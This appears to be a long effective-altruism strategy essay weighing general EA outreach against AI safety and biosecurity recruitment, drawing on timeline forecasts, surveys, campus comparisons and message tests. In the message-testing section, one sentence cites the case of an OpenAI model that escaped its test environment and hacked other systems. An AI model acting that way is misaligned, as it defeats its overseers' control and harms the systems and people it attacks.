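Another reader who replied to MacAskill challenged the link between long timelines and the value of adaptability. If AI arrives soon, the world may change faster and in stranger ways, so people who can switch quickly would be more useful. In the reader's deliberately exaggerated example, a hundred years pass between the first sentient language model and the point at which society's values become fixed. The study of digital sentience would then probably become an ordinary field without needing EA to start it. If there is only one year, someone has to persuade people to drop what they are doing and work on the problem immediately. The reader granted that more resources should probably go to AI safety if time is short, but found it plausible that EA would be more useful overall.

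So a short deadline doesn't settle the matter, because rapid change can lower *p* at the same time. But with ten years left and half of generalists switching, the specialist still wins unless *p*, the chance that today's field stays best, is below 29 per cent. The example also assumes that people can retrain within months. A biologist who is willing to study digital sentience is little help in a one-year emergency if she needs two years to learn the subject.

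In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill later urged the movement to take on neglected problems of the AI transition, such as the welfare of AI systems, AI persuasion, concentration of power and the governance of space. He argued that these particularly benefit from people who change their minds quickly. But a person can move from AI safety to AI welfare without comparing either with a cause outside AI, such as malaria. If most of the important changes in priorities are between AI problems, a broad AI community could supply much of the flexibility recommended in the reply. EA's wider range of causes matters more if the next priority lies outside AI.

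Koehler considered short AI timelines a strong reason to invest in AI safety, but no reason to build up other fields except where they overlap with AI. So although the argument favours specialists, it doesn't generally support funding biosecurity.

### How far forecasts diverge

In 2026, serious forecasts of when such AI might arrive ranged from the following year to the middle of the century. The earliest came from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they meant AI so capable that a company would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance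 that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Three months earlier, members of the same group had expected it later. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automation of coding, the date he thinks equally likely to be too early or too late, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. At that time Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

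Lifland and colleagues changed their minds in November mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thought that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4 per cent. The new forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate (METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3). The forecasters also published it quickly and warned of possible errors.

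*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, gives much later dates. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction) in 2047. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile across non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Some of the gap with the AI Futures Project therefore comes from the two groups predicting different things, but their definitions are hardly different enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

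The late dates may be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, by his account. However, we can't infer from an error over 18 months how many years to subtract from a forecast for 2050. An earlier review, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found that every group of experts it examined had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

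Forecast timelines can also get longer, as when 80,000 Hours dropped "AGI by 2030" and came to favour 2030 to 2035. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science, but he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

The next table shows the illustrative model's results for these dates. The model counts time from the end of 2026 and assumes that half of generalists switch when they should. The forecasters define their milestones differently, so treating each one as a deadline is a simplification.

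| Forecast | Deadline | Years left | Confidence above which the specialist wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | about 1 | Neither recruit has started work |
| 80,000 Hours, later end of its 2030–2035 period | 2035 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Ord, as told to Wiblin | 2038 | 12 | 0.34 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2050 | 24 | 0.46 |

If the earliest forecast is right, a funder has no reason to start a two-year training programme in AI safety, because only people who are already skilled, or can become useful within months, will have time to help. For the other dates, the threshold rises from a quarter to just under a half. A funder who is 70 per cent sure of AI would choose the specialist in all three cases, so arguing about whether the deadline is 2035 or 2050 wouldn't change her decision. A better estimate of generalists' relative skill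 might change it, since raising *g* from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the threshold from 0.46 to 0.62 even with the 2050 deadline.

### Acting without knowing the date

Few funders should plan for a single date. Wiblin reports Ord's view that people shouldn't use broad uncertainty as a reason to choose whichever timeline suits them. Governments should hedge against AI arriving early while building institutions and movements that may take many years.

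Suppose a funder gives equal odds to a deadline three years away and one 23 years away. In the early case the specialist works for one year and the generalist doesn't start. In the late case the specialist works for 21 years and the generalist for 19. The specialist comes out ahead if *p* is above 0.41. The threshold would be 0.46 if the funder had ruled out the early case. A 50 per cent chance of AI within three years hardly changes the answer, because nearly all the working years fall in the late case.

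That result depends on counting every year of work equally. If a year's work is worth ten times as much before an early deadline as before a late one, the threshold drops to 0.16. Some people think early years do count for more, because the problem is more neglected and the danger of AI taking control from humanity is greater. Forethought replies that it also matters how good the future would be if humanity avoided that danger. Taylor and MacAskill separately estimated that such a future would be 29 and 54 per cent more valuable if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. On those figures, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the later case would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one to do as much good. They put little trust in the numbers, and wrote that they could easily have reversed the order if they had made the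 estimates on a different day.

They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can begin immediately should focus on the shorter timelines. They think funders should plan for something closer to 2035, because there is little time before 2027 to start projects and train the people who would spend the money. They add that work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer than expected. How far the community can do so depends on whether its members are willing to move and have the skills that another problem needs.

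## Whom each kind of outreach recruits

Organisers can count applications within weeks, but it takes years to see which applicants end up working on AI safety or biosecurity. The evidence for field-specific groups is mostly about applications, while the evidence for EA groups is mostly about careers. Many of those careers began when students who worried about AI had no other group to join.

### The campus comparison of 2023

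Kuhan Jeyapragasan led Stanford's EA group and its Existential Risks Initiative, then co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and helped set up a group at MIT for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In June 2023 he compared EA groups with AI safety groups in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* ("CB" stands for community building). Over the previous year, MIT's AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as its EA programmes, with similar levels of outreach.

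The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen students with olympiad-level results or serious research experience joined the AI programmes, while very few joined the EA ones. Jeyapragasan reported a similar pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though he thought the ratios were slightly lower. Graduate students and professors also engaged much more with AI safety groups than with EA or existential risk groups. An organiser at Carnegie Mellon replied that interest in AI safety was strong there too, and that few people came to both kinds of event.

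Subject matter probably explains much of the difference in seniority. A machine learning professor can teach something at an AI safety seminar but has no special expertise in comparing charities. A faculty member at the University of Buenos Aires emailed students on behalf of a new AI safety group and attended most of its sessions, according to a comment by one of the group's founders on *AI Safety University Organizing*.

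Jeyapragasan calls the campus results "experimental data" in his summary, but nobody assigned students or universities to one programme or the other. He later calls the MIT figure anecdotal, which is more accurate. It comes from one organiser, who already favoured moving resources to AI safety, and it covers a year in which ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation and the collapse of FTX damaged EA's reputation. The ratio could have been much lower in 2019. It could be higher today, but that wouldn't make the outreach more valuable because, as Jeyapragasan himself worried, students who already follow AI news may find the field without a student group.

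A lead in applications can also disappear by the time people choose jobs. Suppose 500 students apply to an AI safety programme and 100 to an EA programme, and ten from each later work on AI safety. If five of the AI safety programme's ten would have entered the field anyway, and none of the EA programme's ten would have, the EA programme has added twice as many people to the field. Real numbers could as easily favour the AI safety programme. Jeyapragasan thought many of the people he expected to have the most impact had joined EA first and would not initially have joined an AI safety group.

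He moved further in this direction later that year, in an EA Global discussion published as *Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)*. He said he had been surprised that many of the people who became most involved in his AI safety group had either come from EA or joined it afterwards. He now thought EA cultivated a rare willingness to act on one's beliefs. His observation is compatible with the lack of overlap at Carnegie Mellon, because an AI safety group can attract a large audience that has no interest in EA and still depend on EA for many of the people who do the most work.

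### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work. It wanted to know what had led them to that work so that it could make better grants. It invited 242 people, and 217 replied. Each respondent received $200, or had it donated to charity, for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

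Respondents first heard of EA or related ideas at an average age of about 21, and 27 per cent had heard of them by 18. The most common introduction was through a friend, partner or relative. Someone the respondent knew played some part in 36 per cent of cases, according to Open Philanthropy, but no single person introduced more than two respondents. Others came across the 80,000 Hours website, read Peter Singer or William MacAskill, or attended an EA group's event. School and university classes, nearly all in philosophy, accounted for about 4 per cent.

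Open Philanthropy also asked what had most increased the good that respondents expected to do. Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, lists the influences that did well on several measures:

- 80,000 Hours, CEA, and local and university EA groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the works of Nick Bostrom, who directed it
- the works of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and of Peter Singer

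Respondents spread the credit across community-building efforts much more evenly than Rose had thought they might. Rose had considered it plausible that a few efforts would prove more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. When respondents could also name individuals they had talked to, they gave about 40 per cent of the credit to organisations, 30 per cent to specific people, 15 per cent to books and other writing, and 10 per cent to groups and discussion sites.

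University groups received most of the credit that went to groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55 per cent of it. Rose named MIT and Princeton as places where EA groups might have achieved much more, so the fivefold gap that Jeyapragasan later reported comes from a campus where EA had been weak. AI safety had not been very active there either, which makes the comparison fairer for someone starting from scratch. But it is a poor guide to what would happen if a funder replaced a strong EA group, such as Oxford's, with an AI safety group.

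Open Philanthropy's sampling method favours the umbrella route. It asked well-connected advisers to recommend people with promising careers, and it looked for people familiar enough with EA ideas, or close enough to someone in the community, not to find the questions strange. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that respondents were asked to assess. Suppose 100 people entered AI safety through EA and another 100 through university laboratories, and the advisers knew 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. In a sample of the people they knew, 80 per cent would have come through EA, though the true share was half. Rose also warned that the survey mostly recorded successes. Someone whom an EA group had put off entirely would not have been invited.

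Open Philanthropy's survey also can't show how many respondents came to AI by comparing it with problems such as malaria or factory farming. Its definition of "EA/EA-adjacent ideas" included work on global catastrophic risk, and ideas about improving the world from the rationalist community, a movement interested in clear reasoning that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. A student who started with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, therefore counted as having encountered these ideas, even if she had not come to AI by comparing causes.

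It is best read as a history of how one well-connected group of longtermists got started. Half of them had encountered the ideas by about 2015, and Rose thought most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018, when BlueDot Impact did not yet exist.

### What newer surveys show

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023 of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations. Open Philanthropy asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. The table gives some of the answers Bergal published.

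| Influence | People who named it | Share | Kind of outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% | Mostly general EA, some AI safety |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% | General careers advice, with AI ranked first |
| EA Global and regional EA conferences | 38 | 12% | General EA |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% | Reasoning and AI risk |
| Redwood Research, including its bootcamps | 9 | 3% | AI safety |
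| MATS | 6 | 2% | AI safety |
| The online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 | 2% | AI safety |

Jessica McCurdy (2024) says in *Rekindling the Fire* that many of the university groups were EA groups and some were not. Describing them as mostly EA is an inference, based on how few AI safety groups were old enough by 2023 to have produced many careers.

Respondents could name several influences, so adding up the rows would overstate EA's share. Between 20 and 32 per cent named 80,000 Hours or an EA conference as a major influence, depending on how many named both. Including university groups could raise the figure to 57 per cent. The three AI safety programmes in the table influenced at most 20 respondents, or 6 per cent. But these programmes had had little time to influence people, since Open Philanthropy found in 2020 that people took two to four years from first hearing of these ideas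 to coming to its advisers' attention.

If Open Philanthropy again relied on its own contacts, the 2023 figures also overstate EA's share of the whole field. They don't separate AI safety from biosecurity, so a biosecurity funder can't use them to learn how people enter that field. Comparing the two surveys can't show a trend, because the published 2020 results mostly divide credit among influences, whereas the 2023 results count the people who named each one.

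Bergal also collected career stories from eight people whose work she considers important. Four of them got involved in EA before they began working on AI safety or related projects, including Ryan Kidd, who helped run an EA group in Queensland and now co-leads MATS. A fifth began at Harvard with a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and weekly dinners on the subject, because the university had no formal AI safety group at the time. The other three seem to have started with AI itself. One joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety team, and one had expected human-level AI since high school. The third received *Superintelligence* in his first week at university and went on to found Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception. A funder chose these eight people, and they are few, so their stories can't establish how common each route is. They do show that the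 direct route produces founders and researchers as well as applicants, though sometimes with EA's help, since Apollo's founder began his safety research with a grant from EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund.

Surveys of the EA community can't fill the gap. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 50.7 per cent of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in EA, rising to 58 per cent in *EA Survey 2022*. These surveys are for people who already have some connection to EA, so a software engineer who took an AI safety course, changed jobs and never thought about EA would be unlikely to answer one. The increase is evidence that 80,000 Hours became more important for recruitment into EA, but not that EA became more important for recruitment into AI safety.

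80,000 Hours no longer fits neatly into one category. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it described itself as still a top entry point into the EA community, despite its turn to AGI (80,000 Hours, 2025). Someone who finds its website today and takes a job in AI safety has used an EA organisation, but may never have seriously considered another cause.

Asking people how they identify wouldn't solve this problem. In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Mjreard describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Counting people by their current label would leave this group out of EA's total, even though EA recruited them.

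EA's share of new recruits to AI safety has probably fallen since 2023, because AI is far better known and large courses now recruit engineers and officials directly. But these surveys don't show how far, so funders have reason to doubt any precise figure. A useful survey would ask new staff across the whole field what they first encountered, when they encountered it, and what they would probably be doing otherwise.

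### McCurdy's case for EA groups

Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's support for groups and now leads its work on growth, published a companion to Jeyapragasan's post on the same day, titled *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* ("AIS" stands for AI safety). She wrote that she was fairly confused about which kind of community building was more valuable, and thought either could be very valuable. She concentrated on reasons a student might not want to run an AI safety group, since Jeyapragasan had made the case for doing so.

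Her main advice was that organisers should do what they would be excellent at. An organiser of a technical AI safety group needs to know the subject well, enjoy it, and be credible to professors. Many good EA organisers don't meet that description. EA groups also produce people who work on AI safety, so an excellent EA group may produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group. An EA organiser may also find someone better suited to start the AI safety group.

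She was cautious about the early successes of AI safety groups. The groups were about a year old and based at top universities, with unusually talented organisers and a lot of money. Other universities might not be able to repeat their success, and the next generation of organisers might not sustain it. She also noticed that EA groups had crowded out almost all the student groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. AI safety groups could do the same to EA groups without anyone having decided that this was a good idea.

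McCurdy also doubted that the usual student group suited AI safety. The field needed senior researchers and project managers, among others, and she would look for them in PhD programmes, workplaces and consulting networks before undergraduate social groups. In her rough picture of a good outcome, the five to fifteen best universities for AI would have strong AI safety groups, alongside EA groups for people who wanted to compare causes. CEA would keep helping students start EA groups at other universities.

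By 2024 she was more confident, and argued in *Rekindling the Fire* that people had overcorrected towards AI safety groups and should put a little more effort into EA. University groups had ranked first in Open Philanthropy's latest list of influences, and 36.8 per cent of respondents to the 2022 EA Survey said an EA group had helped them get involved. She thought groups worked through repeated contact. For instance, she had privately agreed with Giving What We Can's pledge for some time, but took it only after seeing people she respected do so.

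Her examples of former EA organisers suggest that EA's contribution to AI safety may be larger than a count of recruits would indicate, because counting each organiser as one recruit leaves out the people their programmes have trained. Kidd helped build MATS, and Dewi Erwan started BlueDot Impact out of his work with Cambridge's EA group. Jeyapragasan took what he had learned at Stanford to MIT's AI safety group.

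More recently, McCurdy wrote that a former co-organiser had sent her a list of 15 people from their old university group who were doing important work on global catastrophic risks. All had graduated within the past five years, and some were influential in American AI policy. Another former member runs a large global health organisation, and another does research for the charity evaluator GiveWell. McCurdy acknowledged that her group's results were better than the median. She didn't say how many members the group had or what the 15 would otherwise have done, so the list shows that an EA group can produce such careers quickly, but not how often groups do so.

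McCurdy's examples have another weakness as a guide to future grants. Many of the people she names joined EA groups when there was no AI safety group nearby, and some of them would join an AI safety group today. *Why EA Community building*, a defence of EA groups written with advice from CEA's groups team, accepts that an EA group makes less difference by attracting people whom a nearby AI safety group would also attract. But according to the post, each kind of group would probably still reach talented people whom the other would miss. Some people want to know how to do the most good or live a good life, and a talk on machine learning wouldn't attract them.

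A reader of that post asked why anyone should fund EA in general if the aim was to attract people to AI safety. For a funder who cares only about AI, an EA group is worth supporting if it finds founders and researchers whom an AI safety group would have missed. A funder who also values the global health executive and the GiveWell researcher has more reason to support the group.

### A comparison that could settle it

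One reader of Jeyapragasan's post suggested that EA funders invest in AI safety communities for a couple of years, then check whether the communities had lasted and produced safety work that would not have happened otherwise. Two years would be long enough to learn whether a group survives, but too short to learn where most of its members end up working. McCurdy estimates that about two years often pass between an organiser's intervention and a high-impact job, and first-year undergraduates take longer than that to graduate.

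A better test would begin with universities that have neither kind of group. The researchers would match them by size, selectivity and strength in computer science, then choose at random which get a paid AI safety organiser, which get a paid EA organiser, and which get neither yet. Both kinds of organiser would have the same budget and access to students. After five years, evaluators who didn't know which organiser, if any, a university had would count how many of its students were working on AI safety, biosecurity or another important cause, and how many were working to make AI more powerful. They would include students who had never joined a group, because comparing only applicants would confuse the groups' effects on students with differences in whom they attracted. The universities without a group would show how many students enter these fields anyway.

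The study does not need to be enormous. Suppose an EA group leads to two additional careers in AI safety and an AI safety group leads to four, at universities where nobody would otherwise enter the field. If the results varied only by chance, about 12 universities of each kind would give an 80 per cent probability of detecting the difference. Real universities vary far more than that, since four groups dominated the 2020 survey, so the researchers would need to include more universities or match them very closely.

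Funders who don't want to leave some universities without a group for five years could open the groups in stages, in random order, and compare students who graduated before a group arrived with those who had time to join it. It would be cheaper still to send random email invitations at a single university, some to an AI safety course and some to an EA course. Funders would learn within a term whether the fivefold difference in applications holds for similar students, although friends who received different invitations would talk to each other. If the study of whole universities began in autumn 2027, its career results would be available in 2032, but a funder could ask in 2029 for a count of the students who had completed a research placement or taken a first job in one of the fields.

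## What to tell newcomers: longtermism, existential risk or one problem

An organiser who wants recruits for AI safety or biosecurity can start by talking about future generations, about the listener's own chance of dying in a catastrophe, or about one technical problem. In February 2022 Nanda argued that newcomers don't need the appeal to future generations. He thought either of two claims was enough: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that biological risks have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. (His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 per cent.) Both claims sound strange to most people, and he wanted newcomers to question them rather than moral philosophy.

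Two months later, Scott Alexander (2022) made the same case more bluntly in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*. He wrote that people were opening conversations about AI by asking listeners to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves, even though AI might kill the listeners and everyone they knew. He thought philosophers whose real motive was longtermism should say so, but he preferred to argue with everyone else about whether the risk was high.

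### The cost per life, counting only people alive now

Nanda's two thresholds concern the size of the risk. A funder also needs to know how much of it her money would remove.

Suppose that $1 billion lowers the chance that all 8.2 billion people die by 0.1 percentage points. That saves 8.2 million expected lives, at about $122 each. If the same money lowers the chance by 0.0001 percentage points, it saves 8,200 expected lives, at about $122,000 each. For comparison, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost of $5,500 per life saved for the money GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation's mosquito nets in 2022–2024.

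| Fall in the chance of extinction for $1 billion | Expected lives saved among the living | Cost per life | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $122 | 45 times cheaper |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $1,220 | 4.5 times cheaper |
| About 1 in 45,000 | 182,000 | $5,500 | Equal |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | $122,000 | 22 times dearer |

If the money lowers the chance of extinction by less than about one in 45,000, it would do more good buying mosquito nets, unless people who don't yet exist count for something. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, the donor would have to think extinction at least 22 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive to prefer reducing the risk to buying nets. Assuming she values future people as much as present ones, extinction would have to prevent about 21 more generations of the present size.

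She could also reject longtermism and still count some people not yet born. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, an EA Forum post, gives the example of a government deciding whether to pay for a project that would help floodplain residents in 2042. Someone who gives the next three generations the same weight as the present one should accept a reduction of about one in 180,000.

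*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) put AI safety at about $375 per life, counting only current lives. This assumed that spending $3 billion over 30 years would cut a 10 per cent risk to 9.9 per cent. For biosecurity, Lifland started from a figure of $104,167 per life and divided it by roughly a hundred, to $1,000, because the figure was described as conservative in its source and because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. He put animal welfare at $450 for the equivalent of a human life, and malaria nets at $4,500. Since these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, he concluded that the options were about equally good and that giving existential risk strong priority might require caring about future people.

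Gregory Lewis reached a less favourable result in 2018, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century and a project that cost $1 billion a year and removed a hundredth of that risk. The average cost was $9,200 per year of life, or roughly $300,000 per person, since the average person had 32.5 years left. He called this a good buy by the standards of rich countries' health spending, but worse than the best global health programmes. Lewis and Lifland both left out future people, so nearly all of the 800-fold gap between Lifland's $375 and Lewis's $300,000 comes from their assumptions about the risk and how easily money reduces it.

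The cost per life also rises as a field grows. A reader of Lifland's post guessed that after the first billion dollars, returns to existential risk work would fall by a factor of 10 to 100. That would raise the most favourable figure in the table to between $1,220 and $12,200 per life, which could be better or worse than nets.

A newcomer usually has a career to offer, not $1 billion. Suppose 10,000 people, over their careers, lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each saves an average of 8,200 expected lives, while a donor who gives $10,000 a year for bed nets over 40 years saves about 73. If the last person to join the field contributes only a hundredth of the average, she saves 82, nearly the same as the donor. So Nanda's shortcut is safest for a recruit who is joining a small field or is unusually well suited to it.

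All of this still depends on altruism towards strangers. "You might die" is an effective way to get attention, but taken literally it is a poor reason to change jobs. Someone whose career lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million has lowered her own chance of dying by the same amount, which she could probably achieve by driving a little less. Lifland observed that people who care only about themselves or their families would do better to enjoy their lives.

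### What recruits may do differently without longtermism

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. Alexandrie and Eden explain in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that he thought the second much worse because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. If only people alive now count, the first catastrophe is 99 per cent as bad as the second. Someone with that view should worry more about a disaster that kills half the world than about extinction if the disaster is more than twice as likely. They would also see less point in refuges meant to keep a few thousand people alive.

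Nanda accepted this but didn't much mind, because the collapse of civilisation seemed bad enough to devote a career to preventing. He also found it easier to see how AI could kill everyone than how a pandemic could, so the distinction probably matters more in biosecurity. Even there, one of Lewis's readers pointed out, efforts to stop an extinction-level pathogen also reduce the risk of an attack that kills 100 million people. The reader thought this might make the work about ten times as valuable to someone who counts only people alive today.

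Other problems lose more of their urgency when the far future is left out. In a comment on Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill wrote that people might solve the technical problem of controlling AI and then use AI to make bad values permanent, which he thought could lose a large part of the future's expected value. Another reader noted that a longtermist wants to lower existential risk permanently, whereas someone concerned with people alive today may be satisfied if it stays low for her lifetime. An organiser recruiting people to prevent bad values from becoming permanent, or to keep existential risk low permanently, has to talk about the far future.

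MacAskill also worried that some recruits might end up disagreeing with longtermists about how fast to develop AI. If safe AI could give people now alive enormously long and happy lives, those who care only about the living may want it as soon as possible. Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 per cent, and that the technology would end death from disease and old age. The delay would save 82 million expected lives, but about 60 million people die each year, so several hundred million people whom the technology could have saved would die in the meantime. A longtermist would still wait, while someone who counts only the living has a good argument for going ahead. *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) supports the premise by treating life extension as an important part of what existing people could gain from advanced technology. This is a reason to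 discuss the speed of AI development with recruits before assuming that they agree about it, though it doesn't make the near-term pitch wrong.

MacAskill's more general advice was to promote goals rather than the means to them. People who give up meat for their health may swap beef for chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Likewise, if AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear of imminent death might move to something unrelated, whereas longtermists would look for the next-best way to protect the future. Nanda conceded that a movement built on his pitch might miss the next important cause, so he still wanted cause neutrality taught at a later stage.

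On the other side, a reply to MacAskill pointed out that AI safety recruits have to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so starting with longtermism only adds a step. That seems right for a course that teaches only AI safety, but it is less convincing for a student group whose members may end up working on value change or on a problem nobody has identified yet.

Lifland also argued that if organisers prioritise AI partly because extinction would cut off all future generations, it is somewhat misleading to tell recruits that concern for people alive today leads to the same priority. Alexander admitted in the discussion that his own view rested on a sense that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Zabel had the opposite worry, that it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA while expecting them to end up working on existential risk. Organisers can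 avoid both problems by opening with the risk and then saying that future generations are part of their own reason for working on it, which is roughly the order Lifland suggested.

### What message tests have found

In 2022 MacAskill doubted that messages about longtermism were less persuasive than messages about existential risk. He said the two had done about equally well in an early test by Rethink Priorities, which surveys public opinion. A reader objected that two of the three most popular messages were mainly about risk.

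In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three further pilot studies in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. In one, about 2,100 American adults saw names of ideas, descriptions of them, or both. Longtermism did poorly in all three conditions, and more people chose it as their least favourite than any other item. In a second study, about 1,200 British adults saw names with descriptions and rated how much they liked each on a seven-point scale.

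| Idea | Average rating | People expected to like AI safety more |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

An expected 51 per cent is practically a tie, so the study gives no reason to prefer a single problem to the broader category of catastrophic risk. Respondents also most wanted to learn about catastrophic risk and AI safety. Pandemic preparedness was popular, but respondents were much less curious about it, perhaps because they felt they had heard enough about it since Covid-19.

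The wording may explain part of longtermism's low score. In the American study, Rethink Priorities described longtermism as a moral view about a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", and catastrophic risk reduction as a field dealing with pandemics, nuclear war and other named threats. Respondents may have reacted more to the abstraction than to the idea that future people matter. In the earlier test that MacAskill cited, a message about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children" was among the three most popular.

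The remaining study, of about 1,400 American adults, compared milder and more controversial descriptions of each cause. For AI, the milder description was about making AI safe "through research and regulation", and the more controversial one mentioned human extinction. People generally preferred the milder descriptions, though the two did equally well for pandemics.

Relying on organisers' intuitions instead would be unwise. When Rethink Priorities invited people to bet on six of its results, bettors favoured the wrong answer in four. They thought, for instance, that the British public would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

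Later tests are also discouraging for the pitch that Nanda and Alexander wanted to use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised people most, and existential risk came last in every group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that campaigners for AI safeguards begin with present harms such as lost jobs, continue with the recent case of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turn to catastrophe. This recommendation is based on the consultancy's own focus groups, so it is weaker evidence than a large randomised survey.

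Most people accept the extinction message when asked about it, though agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of the public agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 per cent disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more.

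### Liking a message and changing a career

None of these studies measured whether anyone took a course or changed jobs. Noah Wilson found that after an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks, 79 per cent of participants in his pilot reported more concern and 80 per cent reported more support for federal regulation. That finding is useful to campaigners but of little use to a career organisation, because a person can support regulation without considering a job in the field.

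Public campaigns and recruitment also need different audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety groups have turned to popular video after a decade of mostly addressing elite institutions. One paid collaboration for the campaign group ControlAI reached 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. A campaign needs mild concern from many people, whereas a field may need only a few hundred who care enough to retrain. Suppose 1,000 students hear each of two talks. If 800 like the first and one changes career, while 400 like the second and four change career, a recruiter should choose the second, even though the first would get a higher average rating.

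Rethink Priorities planned to show people adverts at random and count how many wanted to join a mailing list. That count would be closer to what a recruiter needs, though interest in a mailing list is still several steps from taking a job.

The evidence about careers is so far mostly personal. Robinson, CEA's chief executive, says a friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. A job at Open Philanthropy, which then worked largely on global health and was looking for ways to do as much good as possible, drew him in. He still thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged technologists. He changed his mind after many hours of talking with colleagues who disagreed with him about causes but shared his values. They were often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor.

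Jeyapragasan, the organiser who compared campus groups, had the opposite impression of the field. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, he wrote that a large portion of people working full-time on existential risk from AI, perhaps most, were not motivated mainly by impartial or future-focused altruism. *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification* (2023) similarly reports that many people in AI and pandemic work are not much motivated by the long-term future. But Jeyapragasan wondered whether strong ethical commitments mattered more for lasting career changes than he had assumed, because people who joined for other reasons might decide their chance of making a difference was too small and leave.

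Robinson is a capable person who ignored direct arguments about AI and later accepted them through EA. But he is only one case, and he grants that others may have the opposite experience. AI also advanced a great deal between his friend's first attempt to persuade him and his change of mind, so the same arguments might have worked later without EA. Jeyapragasan's report covers more people, but he gives no count, and people's present motives don't show what first brought them in. For example, Nanda accepts the argument about risk but finds it easier to get his day-to-day motivation from intellectual satisfaction and the company of people in EA.

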